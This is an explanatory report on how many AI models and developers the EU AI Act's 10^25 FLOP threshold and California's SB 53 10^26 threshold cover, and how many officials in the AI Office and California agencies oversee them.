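# How many models and developers frontier AI thresholds cover, and how many officials oversee them

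## The two thresholds and the bodies that enforce them

The European Union and California each have a law that places extra safety duties on the developers of the most powerful AI models. The EU's AI Act, a broad regulation that entered into force on 1 August 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. Both laws identify the most powerful models by the amount of computation used to train them. The threshold is 10^25 arithmetic operations in the EU and 10^26 in California.

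A few public bodies with limited staff, in Brussels and Sacramento, supervise the models and companies above the thresholds. How well either law works depends partly on whether these bodies have enough people for the job.

### Training compute and FLOP

An AI model of this kind consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer's computers adjust repeatedly during training to improve the model's outputs. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, mostly multiplying and adding decimal numbers. Each of these calculations is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it.

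The number 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros, and

10^26 = 10 × 10^25

so a model at California's line has taken ten times as much computation as a model at the EU's. Suppose a developer owns 10,000 chips and each one keeps up 10^15 operations a second (a round figure, chosen for easy arithmetic). Together the chips perform 10^19 operations a second. They reach 10^25 after a million seconds, which is about 12 days, and 10^26 after about 116 days.

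The same abbreviation often means operations per second, a measure of speed, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. In its analysis *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mistakenly gave the threshold of an earlier bill as 10^26 operations "per second". The thresholds in both laws are totals, so a developer with slow chips can also cross them by training for longer.

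Both laws count computing power used beyond the main training run. *Recital 111* of the AI Act's preamble, as published by the European Commission (the EU's executive), lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning among the activities that count. California's SB 53, as reproduced by GovBuddy, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The two lists differ slightly, but a model above California's threshold is generally above the EU's too.

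### The EU rule and the AI Office

The EU uses training compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 51*, current to 27 July 2026, a general-purpose AI model belongs to the strictest class, models "with systemic risk", if it has high-impact capabilities. Recital 111 explains these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to establish directly, Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities unless its provider, the company that develops it and places it on the EU market, can show otherwise.

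*Article 52*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that a model will meet it. The provider may argue in the notification that its model is an exception to the presumption, and the Commission may accept or reject the argument. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It can change the threshold itself through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. A Commission factsheet, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, described the threshold in May 2026 as "currently under review", but the July text still sets it at 10^25.

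Providers of general-purpose models have had legal duties since 2 August 2025, when the chapter on those models began to apply. Article 113 (ai-act-law.eu's edition) set that date but delayed the article on fines. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that the Commission would be able to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines only from 2 August 2026. In early October 2026, those powers were about two months old.

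The Commission's formal powers are considerable. According to its question-and-answer page, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can request information, get access to a model for evaluation, order a provider to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. But the Commission plays down the change on the same page. Its officials spent the first year in what they call technical compliance dialogues with providers, and they intend to continue these and use the formal powers when talking is not enough.

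According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, has sole authority to enforce the Act's provisions on general-purpose models. National authorities in the member states enforce the Act for many other AI systems. The number of EU officials overseeing the most powerful models therefore depends on the AI Office's staffing.

A headcount for the whole AI Office will overstate the number of people who oversee frontier models, because the office has other duties. It also writes guidelines and codes of practice, and it supervises ordinary general-purpose models, which the Commission's guidelines define as starting at 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold. According to the Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the office also enforces the Act's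 transparency rules and its bans on harmful practices when the same company makes both the AI system and its underlying model, or when the AI system is part of a very large online platform or search engine.

The Commission's press release of 31 July 2026 also mentions outside help from a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, which had recently held its first meeting, and from a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate. The panel's members advise the AI Office and the national authorities, so a count of the office's own staff should exclude them.

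### The California rule and its three agencies

California's SB 53 applies its thresholds to developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must publish basic information about each new model and report serious safety incidents. Large ones must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of certain risk assessments. These duties began on 1 January 2026.

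The Commission can apply its rules to a model below the threshold or exempt one above it, but no California official can do either. A developer whose model was trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is outside California's law, however capable the model is.

In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill with the same 10^26 figure. It would have created a dedicated regulator, the Board of Frontier Models, with the power to update the law's scope by regulation, but Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 contains no such board and divides the work among existing bodies that already had many other duties.

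Only the Attorney General, the state's chief law officer, can sue for the law's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a company that has crossed 10^26 operations but has modest revenue must meet the basic duties without facing that penalty. Starting in 2027, the Attorney General must also publish a yearly anonymised summary of whistleblower reports.

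Companies and members of the public report incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a portal linked from its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Cal OES must review every incident report from a frontier developer and may review those from the public. It also receives large developers' summaries of the risks from models they use internally. From 2027, it must send the legislature and the Governor an annual report on incidents.

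By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but it cannot change them itself. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust the scope by regulation, but late amendments removed that power, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Changing California's threshold therefore requires a new statute, whereas the EU can change its threshold by delegated act.

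SB 53 does not let any of the three agencies demand access to a model and test it. California's officials mainly read what companies send them or publish, and the Attorney General can sue a large developer that breaks the rules. Because officials in Sacramento and Brussels do different jobs, their staff numbers are not directly comparable.

### The threshold as a filter

Training compute is a crude measure of danger, as lawmakers recognised. Recital 111 calls it only "one of the relevant approximations" for what a model can do. *Recital 112*, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces online, points out that training takes considerable planning, including allocating computing resources in advance. This makes compute a practical measure, because a company can tell early on that its model will cross the threshold, whereas the model's capabilities can't be tested until it exists. California's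 legislators had similar concerns and told the Department of Technology to favour definitions that developers can apply before training starts and outsiders can verify.

They also wanted to leave most companies alone. The findings at the start of SB 53 include the aim of catching serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The revenue test narrows the group of companies further, and the Assembly committee explained it as a way to put the heavier duties on better-resourced firms.

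A threshold strongly affects the regulator's workload, though neither Recital 111 nor the findings in SB 53 mention this. It excludes nearly all models, so a small staff can spend its time on the few companies that remain instead of examining every model on the market to find out which ones need scrutiny. This works only while few companies remain. Because the number in the statute is fixed and developers keep training larger models, the number of covered models and developers can grow without a change in the law. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the EU threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite calls from experts and EU governments.

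In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the largest ones, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public false confidence. A year later he signed a law with the same compute threshold and an added revenue test. Its findings include a statement that models behind the frontier may one day need legislation of their own. Newsom's objection has merit, but lowering the threshold would require either more officials or less scrutiny of each company, because it would catch more of the dangerous small models along with a far larger number of harmless ones.

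Outside observers have worried about both how many companies the thresholds cover and how many officials oversee them. The Reason Foundation, in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, argues that SB 53's value will depend partly on whether the state keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date. Lawfare, in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

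### Counting models and counting companies

The EU classifies models and California classifies developers, so the number covered depends on the unit counted. In the EU, providers notify the Commission of each model separately, and Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models. Three invented companies, all of which sell in the EU, show how much the results can differ.

| Company | Annual revenue | Models, by training compute |
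|---|---|---|
| A | $20 billion | Four at 3 × 10^25, one at 2 × 10^26 |
| B | $2 billion | Two at 5 × 10^25 |
| C | $100 million | One at 1.5 × 10^26 |

All eight models are above the EU threshold, and they belong to three providers. In California, only A and C are frontier developers, because B has never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Of the two, only A is a large frontier developer. The number the laws cover in this small market is therefore eight, three, two or one, depending on whether we count models, providers, frontier developers or large frontier developers.

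The counts can also change independently. If A releases another model, trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the EU's count of models rises to nine and the other three counts don't change. If C's revenue exceeds $500 million, California's count of large frontier developers rises to two the following January, even if no one has trained a new model.

Staffing needs depend on the number of models and the number of companies, because some of the work comes with each model and some with each company. Officials have to start at least partly afresh when they evaluate a new model, but they can read a company's safety framework as one document, however many models it applies to. If ten officials supervised the three invented providers under the EU rule, there would be more than three officials per company but only one and a quarter per model.

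## How many models and providers the EU threshold covers

There is no public official figure for how many models or providers fall under the AI Act's strictest rules. The best outside estimate comes from *Data on AI Models* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. Epoch had identified over 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. In July 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter wrote that they had assumed about 5 to 15 providers. Their statement appears in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the chapter, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

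| What the number counts | Latest figure | Date | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumed models (outsiders estimate that they are above 10^25 FLOP) | Over 30 | June 2025 | Estimate by Epoch AI |
| Notified models (the provider has told the Commission) | None found | October 2026 | Official, apparently unpublished |
| Models on the public list that Article 52 requires | No list found | October 2026 | Official, apparently unpublished |
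| Providers of models with systemic risk | About 5 to 15 | July 2025 | Working assumption of the Code's drafters |

The number of models that companies notify to the Commission can differ a lot from the number that outsiders place above the threshold, without anyone breaking the law. A company may notify the Commission of a model still in training that outsiders don't know about. A model that outsiders place above the threshold may have received an exemption, or be old enough that its provider has until August 2027 to comply.

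### Notification, contest and designation

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission will interpret the Act when enforcing it, though they do not bind providers. The Commission expects a provider to estimate a model's total training compute before the large pre-training run, the long first stage that gives a model its general abilities. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission.

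If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must still track its compute use during and after training, because later work on the model can push the total over. Suppose pre-training takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP and a round of reinforcement learning adds 3 × 10^24. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 exceeds the threshold, and the two weeks start when the provider learns that the model will cross it.

The notification must give the compute estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider arrived at it. The Commission accepts any method that the provider believes to be accurate within 30% of the reported figure, so a model's actual compute may be on the other side of the threshold from its estimate. A provider that estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and so does not notify, may have used up to 1.17 × 10^25. Another that reports 1.4 × 10^25 may have used only 9.8 × 10^24. Companies that have signed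 the Code of Practice must also confirm their safety framework, which describes how they manage the most serious risks, within four weeks of notifying and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market.

A provider that contests the classification in its notification must show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities or, exceptionally, that it poses no systemic risk despite having them. The Commission advises the provider to supply benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished, along with details such as the model's architecture and size. It will not exempt a model because the provider has added safeguards, since the underlying risk still needs managing.

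The extra duties continue while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its reply. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end on the day the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later on other grounds.

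This route could become important as models grow. Because the Act measures high-impact capabilities against the most advanced models, the Commission expects the required level to rise over time. It will also consider how far a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider of a new model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore have a better case today than in 2023, when few models were larger. In their July 2025 statement, the Code's drafters asked for a "rapid and reliable mechanism" for such challenges.

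The Commission can itself designate a model in two situations. If the provider failed to give a required notification, the duties apply from when the model met the condition, and the provider may be fined. If the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, judged by the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, the duties begin only when the provider learns of the decision.

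The Annex XIII criteria include the number of users, and the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) argue in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* that a widely used model can do harm even if it is far from the frontier, for example by nudging millions of people towards the same political bias. They concede that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. If the Commission adopted their approach, it could add popular models far below 10^25 FLOP to its list, and a count based on compute would miss them.

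Six months after a model is designated under Annex XIII, its provider can ask the Commission to reassess the designation if it has new reasons, and it can ask again six months after a refusal. The European Commission's current text of Article 52 provides no similar option for a model that entered the class through the compute presumption and later fell behind the frontier. Such models may therefore stay in the count for as long as they are available.

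### The missing public list

The Commission must keep the list required by Article 52 up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets and other confidential information. No such list or official count of notifications had been found by early October 2026. The Commission's web page for Article 52 links to the guidelines but not to a list, though the Commission may have published one elsewhere.

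Notifications have probably been coming in for more than a year. The European Commission wanted to be notified by mid-August 2025 of models that were in training or finished on 2 August and due for release afterwards. It comes closest to giving a number on its question-and-answer page about enforcement, where it writes that "most of the relevant providers" have signed the Code of Practice. It must have some total in mind to know this, but it doesn't give one.

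Without the list, outsiders can't check several things that matter:

- whether a model that they estimate to be above the threshold is one the Commission knows about
- whether a provider persuaded the Commission to exempt its model, and how often that happens
- whether the Commission has designated any models itself
- how accurate the outside estimates of training compute are

A public list of models with systemic risk would also help companies that build on other companies' models. Under the guidelines, a company that heavily modifies a model may take on a provider's duties. If the company can't find out or estimate how much compute went into the original, the point at which it takes on those duties depends on whether the original is a model with systemic risk, which the list would show.

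### How Epoch AI counts models above the threshold

Epoch AI's count of models above 10^25 FLOP is the best substitute for an official one. According to its page on these models, Epoch's researchers started with the developers they knew had enough hardware: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, NVIDIA and ByteDance. They reviewed those companies' recent releases exhaustively and looked more briefly at other organisations in Epoch's database.

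They then searched the results of common tests to catch large models from less familiar developers. These tests included MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. They looked for any model that scored at least as well as the weakest of the models they knew to be above 10^25 FLOP, such as the original GPT-4 and Inflection-2.

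When a developer publishes enough detail, estimating compute is simple. For most language models of the standard design, the total is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the weights) and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments on which the model trained. Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters. According to the German article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, the Austrian regulator RTR puts its training compute at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which the formula gives for about 15.6 trillion tokens.

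Many developers disclose neither number. An outsider can then work from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the training time in seconds, H is each chip's top speed in operations per second, and U is the share of that speed the developer achieved. For example, *Compute-intensive models*, an online table that appears to be Epoch's, estimates that training xAI's Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, based on the training time for a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and xAI's public statements about its models.

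The compute estimate for Grok-3 depends heavily on how much of the chips' top speed xAI is assumed to have achieved. A worked example in the Commission's guidelines uses a top speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second for an H100 and assumes that the developer achieves half of it. On those assumptions, the estimate corresponds to about 109 days of training on the whole cluster. If xAI achieved only 30% of the top speed over the same period, the total would be 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

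Both results are far above the EU threshold, which the same cluster would pass in a little over two days at half its top speed. Large errors in these estimates therefore hardly affect the count for the biggest models, but for models near 10^25 FLOP, a wrong guess about utilisation or training time can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

Estimates from test scores are weaker. Developers have learned to get more capability from the same amount of compute, so a newer model can match the original GPT-4 with much less of it. Some developers also use distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train the larger model does not count towards the smaller one's total, so a distilled model may have excellent scores and still be below the threshold.

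Outsiders can also undercount the models above the threshold. If a developer generates training data with an AI model and keeps the data private, the Commission counts the compute used to generate it, including any data the developer discards. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Outsiders seldom know how much data a company has generated this way, so they are likely to underestimate its compute. They will also miss models that a developer has never announced.

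Epoch's total is also old, and no newer count from Epoch has turned up. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens more models were about to pass the threshold, so the number in October 2026 is very likely well above 30. In its forecasting work, Epoch AI counts only models it considers notable. Such totals miss more models as the threshold falls behind the frontier and unremarkable models begin to pass it.

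Tech Jacks Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold*, a post on a technology vendor's blog, gives a much lower count of 12 notable models, which it attributes to an Epoch report from April 2026. That report could not be found, and the post includes a note to verify some of its other figures. The post also describes Epoch's database as cumulative, so a like-for-like count could not have fallen from over 30 to 12. The figure is more believable as a count of developers, since the Longterm Wiki, a reference site that also draws on Epoch's data, lists 12 *organisations* with models above 10^25 FLOP. The post's figure may be a count of organisations mislabelled as models, though it may also come from a narrower selection of models.

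### Versions, modifications and the EU market

A complete and accurate list of the world's large models would still differ from the Commission's, because the law has its own rules about what counts as one model and which models it covers. The guidelines settle only some of the hard cases.

The Commission counts a large pre-training run and everything the same provider later does with the result as one model. A company that fine-tunes a model for coding, updates it twice and sells the results under four names may still have only one model in the legal sense, though Epoch or a journalist might count four. This rule lowers the number of models but not the number of providers, and officials may have to understand several products for a single entry on the Commission's list.

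Outsiders often can't apply the rule because developers rarely reveal which of their products come from the same pre-training run. The Commission's guidelines also don't say clearly whether a distilled model counts as a separate model. If a company trains a small model from scratch to imitate its large one, the small model has had its own pre-training run, which suggests it is separate. But the Commission also mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to tell where a model ends.

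Under the Commission's one-third rule, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For Llama 3 405B, trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, that would take about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the threshold for a whole new model with systemic risk. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, and the Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications would qualify.

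If a company modifying a model can't learn or estimate the original's compute, the Commission instead sets the cutoff at a third of the legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that cutoff is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that modifies a very large model whose developer doesn't disclose its compute may therefore become a provider after using much less compute than the standard rule would require. The law then presumes that the modified version also has high-impact capabilities, and the company must notify the Commission and meet the full set of duties.

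Modifying a model that is below the systemic-risk threshold can also produce one that is above it. For example, one company might train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and a second company might modify it using another 4 × 10^24. The second company counts as a provider because it added more than a third of the original compute. The Commission includes the compute used to train inherited weights, so the new model's total is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold of 10^25. The second company then has to notify the Commission, although the first never did.

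The Act covers a model once its provider makes it available in the EU in the course of business, even for free, including through a chatbot, an app or a programming interface. According to the Commission, the Act also covers a model that a company uses internally for processes that are essential to a service it provides to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. It does not cover a model that stays in a laboratory purely for research.

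A developer can come under the Act even if it sells nothing in the EU. Suppose an American company supplies a model to a customer outside the EU, who builds it into a product and sells that product in France. The American company is the provider unless it has clearly ruled out any use of the model in the EU, in which case the customer is the provider.

A restricted release in the EU also counts as placing a model on the market. According to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos only to selected partners because the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The guidelines set no minimum number of customers, so on the Commission's reading, the model was on the EU market if even one of those partners received access in the EU as part of Anthropic's business.

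Providers that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act's rules for it. This affects most of the evidence about how many models the Act covers. Every model in Epoch's June 2025 count is older than the cut-off, so the later deadline applies to those that were already on the EU market. It also applies to the three models that the Code's drafters gave as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market in July 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

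The extra time appears to apply to notification, since that is one of the Act's obligations for such models. Far fewer models could therefore have been notified than are above the threshold, even if every provider has obeyed the law.

The Commission applies the 2027 deadline to a model from before the cut-off throughout its life, which includes whatever its provider later builds on the same pre-training run. On the guidelines' wording, a company could release a much improved version of an older model in late 2026 and still have until August 2027 to comply. This would favour providers that keep extending old models over those that pre-train new ones, which have to comply at once. Only the providers and the Commission know how many current products are in this position.

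### Which providers probably qualify

The drafters wrote the Code on the assumption that it would apply to 5 to 15 providers, because they understood systemic risk to be specific to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. They had told the AI Office about this assumption publicly and directly. They also warned that the threshold might soon cover more than those models, so the number of providers with models above 10^25 FLOP may turn out to be larger.

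Naming the companies that qualify can provide a rough check on the count. A company qualifies only if it has a model on the EU market that is above the threshold or that the Commission has designated.

| Provider | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Code's drafters name o3 as a covered model | Probable |
| Anthropic | The drafters name Claude 4 Opus | Probable |
| Google | The drafters name Gemini 2.5 Pro | Probable |
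| xAI | Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP | Probable |
| Meta | Llama 3 405B, at an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Probable |
| Mistral | Signed the Code | Doubtful |
| Microsoft | Signed the Code and has enough hardware | Doubtful |
| Amazon | Signed the Code | Doubtful |
| NVIDIA | Has enough hardware | Doubtful |
| ByteDance | Has enough hardware | Doubtful |
| Inflection AI | Inflection-2 is above 10^25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI | Doubtful: an early model whose place on the EU market is unclear |

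Signing the Code is only weak evidence that a company has a model above the threshold, because the Commission also lets companies without one sign the safety chapter. A company's failure to sign doesn't indicate whether it has such a model. Soares reported in July 2026 that Meta had not signed and that Elon Musk's X had signed only the safety chapter, but the legal duties apply to a qualifying company whether it signs or not. The Act exempts open-source models from some of its paperwork, but not if they are models with systemic risk, so Meta gets no exemption for a Llama model in that category, even though anyone can download it.

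Mistral, the main European developer, is one of the doubtful cases. Press reports often list it with the American companies. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), for instance, names it alongside Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, but in a sentence that covers ordinary general-purpose models as well as those with systemic risk. A compute figure for one of Mistral's models, or the Commission's list, would settle its status.

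The largest uncertainty in the count is how many Chinese developers the threshold covers. Epoch's reviewers singled out only ByteDance as having enough hardware. Whether the others are covered depends on their training compute and on whether they supply customers in the EU. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission sent information requests to Chinese firms in August 2026, but the Commission has not said which. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that more than 30 companies received requests about copyright and training data. That number doesn't show how many of them have models with systemic risk. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that companies with such models got extra questions. The AI Office must therefore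 have at least a working list of them.

The table lists five probable providers and six doubtful ones, so the total is between five and eleven, not counting any other Chinese companies. This is consistent with the drafters' assumption and close to the 12 organisations that the Longterm Wiki counts worldwide. The number of providers is easier to estimate than the number of models because a few companies make most of the largest models.

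## How many developers California's law covers

SB 53 probably covers five large frontier developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta. Microsoft, Amazon and a few others may also qualify, but little public evidence shows how much compute they have used. California doesn't publish a count, and the companies seldom disclose the figures needed to determine which of them qualify.

### The compute test

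The definitions in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) build on one another, starting with the foundation model. A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A model that only forecasts the weather would probably not qualify, however much compute was used to train it.

California's law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The EU's threshold doesn't mention integer operations, which are calculations with whole numbers. Because California counts both kinds, a developer can't get below the threshold by switching from one to the other.

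The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can cross the threshold after its original training run, as it can under the EU rule.

If a company downloads a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it slightly, the result is still a frontier model, because the original training counts. But on a plain reading, the company isn't a frontier developer, because the law defines one as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the law's threshold when training the model. The many businesses that adapt large models for their own products therefore don't add to California's count.

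The law covers a developer as soon as it begins training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. At that point the model may be months from completion, and the public may not know it exists. Announcing a plan to train such a model isn't enough. The statute doesn't address developers that begin a run of this size and abandon it at, say, 4 × 10^25 operations.

One qualifying model makes its developer a frontier developer, so further models from the same developer don't change the number covered. The definition covers anyone who "has trained" such a model and sets no time limit, so a company that withdraws its only frontier model appears to remain a frontier developer. The number can fall only if a company closes, one frontier developer buys another, or the legislature changes the definition.

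### The revenue test

The number of large frontier developers can fall more easily, because the revenue test is based only on revenue from the previous calendar year. The table tracks a hypothetical start-up with no affiliates.

| Year | What the start-up does | Gross revenue that year | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Begins a training run in March, planned at 2 × 10^26 operations | $150 million | Frontier developer from March |
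| 2027 | Releases the model | $620 million | Frontier developer |
| 2028 | Trains nothing new | $480 million | Large frontier developer |
| 2029 | Withdraws the model | $300 million | Frontier developer |

The start-up earns more than $500 million in 2027 but doesn't become a large frontier developer until January 2028. A year later it drops back to the lower tier. Profit and money from investors don't count toward the $500 million threshold, so a start-up that has raised $2 billion and sold $50 million worth of services is well below it.

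A developer must count its affiliates' revenue as well as its own. An affiliate is any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, "directly or indirectly". Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, would therefore meet the revenue threshold even if it sold nothing itself. The social network X's revenue counts towards xAI's total because Elon Musk controls both. The statute doesn't limit the count to sales in California.

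The law also doesn't define control or set a percentage of shares that counts as control. This makes no difference for OpenAI or Anthropic, which have large outside investors but earn far more than $500 million on their own. It could matter for a smaller developer whose main backer is a large technology company. If the backer controls the developer, the developer is in the upper tier from the start, but if the backer is only a minority investor, the developer's tier depends on its own revenue.

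Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports that observers worry companies might stay just under 10^26 operations, or organise themselves to avoid the revenue threshold. The second tactic would be difficult because the statute combines affiliates' revenue, so moving sales to a sister company wouldn't help. But the statute doesn't combine affiliates' compute. If one subsidiary pre-trained a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and another refined it with 5 × 10^25, the result would be a frontier model, yet neither subsidiary would have used more than 10^26 operations itself. A court might well reject this reading, because the law instructs courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes.

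### How amendments narrowed the law

In early July 2025 the bill had no revenue test. According to the Assembly committee's July analysis, the bill's duties applied to any "large developer", meaning anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. The committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. By September the threshold had risen to $500 million, and the committee's September analysis lists this increase among several concessions to the bill's opponents.

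The September bill's higher revenue line reduced the number of companies that owe the full set of duties, but its new lower tier extended basic duties to companies the July version would not have covered. A developer above the compute line with $300 million in revenue would have owed the full set under the July amendments and now owes only the basic duties. One with $50 million would have fallen outside the July definition and now owes the basic duties too.

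Raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million probably excluded very few companies. SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which gives a rough idea of what frontier models cost. A company with less than $500 million in revenue needs rich investors or a rich parent company to spend that much on one model, and a parent's revenue counts toward the threshold.

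Another amendment limited the publication and reporting duties to frontier models, which are those above the compute threshold. In the July version, a company that had crossed 10^26 operations owed duties for its foundation models in general, though it could exclude some if its safety protocol explained why they posed no material catastrophic risk. The amendment reduced the number of models covered per company but not the number of companies. The final law's whistleblower protections still cover employees who report catastrophic risks from a frontier developer's smaller foundation models.

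### The lack of an official count

Each company has to determine for itself whether it is a frontier developer under SB 53. The National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) advised companies that develop or deploy frontier models to conduct their own "threshold analysis". The law doesn't create a register of frontier developers or require a company to tell the state that it has become one, and no California agency appears to have published a count by early October 2026.

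Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, probably knows roughly how many large frontier developers there are, because they must send it summaries of their internal risk assessments. The public can't get these summaries, because the law exempts them from the California Public Records Act. From 2027, Cal OES must produce yearly reports on safety incidents, but the information will be anonymised and aggregated, so the reports needn't name or count the developers.

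The documents that companies must publish aren't enough to establish how many developers the law covers. When a frontier developer releases a new frontier model, its transparency report must include the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on them. The report doesn't have to include the model's training compute, which determines whether the law applies to the company.

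The synopsis of the Assembly committee's September analysis describes the covered developers as those with the "most powerful and expensive models" but doesn't count them. Elsewhere the committee gives OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 as examples of modern frontier models. The committee uses the term loosely there to mean the most advanced models of the time, so the examples don't show that any of the four had passed 10^26 operations.

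### What commentators have estimated

The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* estimated that the thresholds captured "only three models", from developers such as OpenAI and xAI, which implies that they covered at most three developers. The article is undated, but the centre must have published it in the last three months of 2025, after Newsom signed the bill and before the law took effect. Parts of it describe an earlier draft. For example, it gives the maximum fine as $10 million instead of $1 million, and it wrongly says that the Attorney General can change the definition of a large developer. These mistakes don't necessarily undermine the estimate, since the compute threshold was 10^26 operations in both the July version and the final law.

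Brookings gives a range of about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but doesn't explain how it arrived at that range. In the same paragraph, it claims that no current model meets the threshold, which it places "several orders of magnitude" above existing training runs. The article is also undated, though it too came out after the signing.

The two claims can't both be right, because a company is a frontier developer only if it has trained or is training a model above the threshold. The claim about models is the doubtful one. California's threshold is only ten times the EU's, and what appears to be Epoch AI's estimate puts xAI's Grok-3 well above it.

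The range of five to eight developers is more believable, but it is best read as an informed guess about which companies are large enough to train such models.

### Published frameworks as evidence

Only large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework under SB 53, so a company that publishes one to comply is in effect admitting that it meets both the compute and revenue tests. This is better evidence than an outside estimate because the company knows its own figures.

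On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with California's law, SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic also intends to use the document, called the Frontier Compliance Framework, for other legal requirements. It has kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy.

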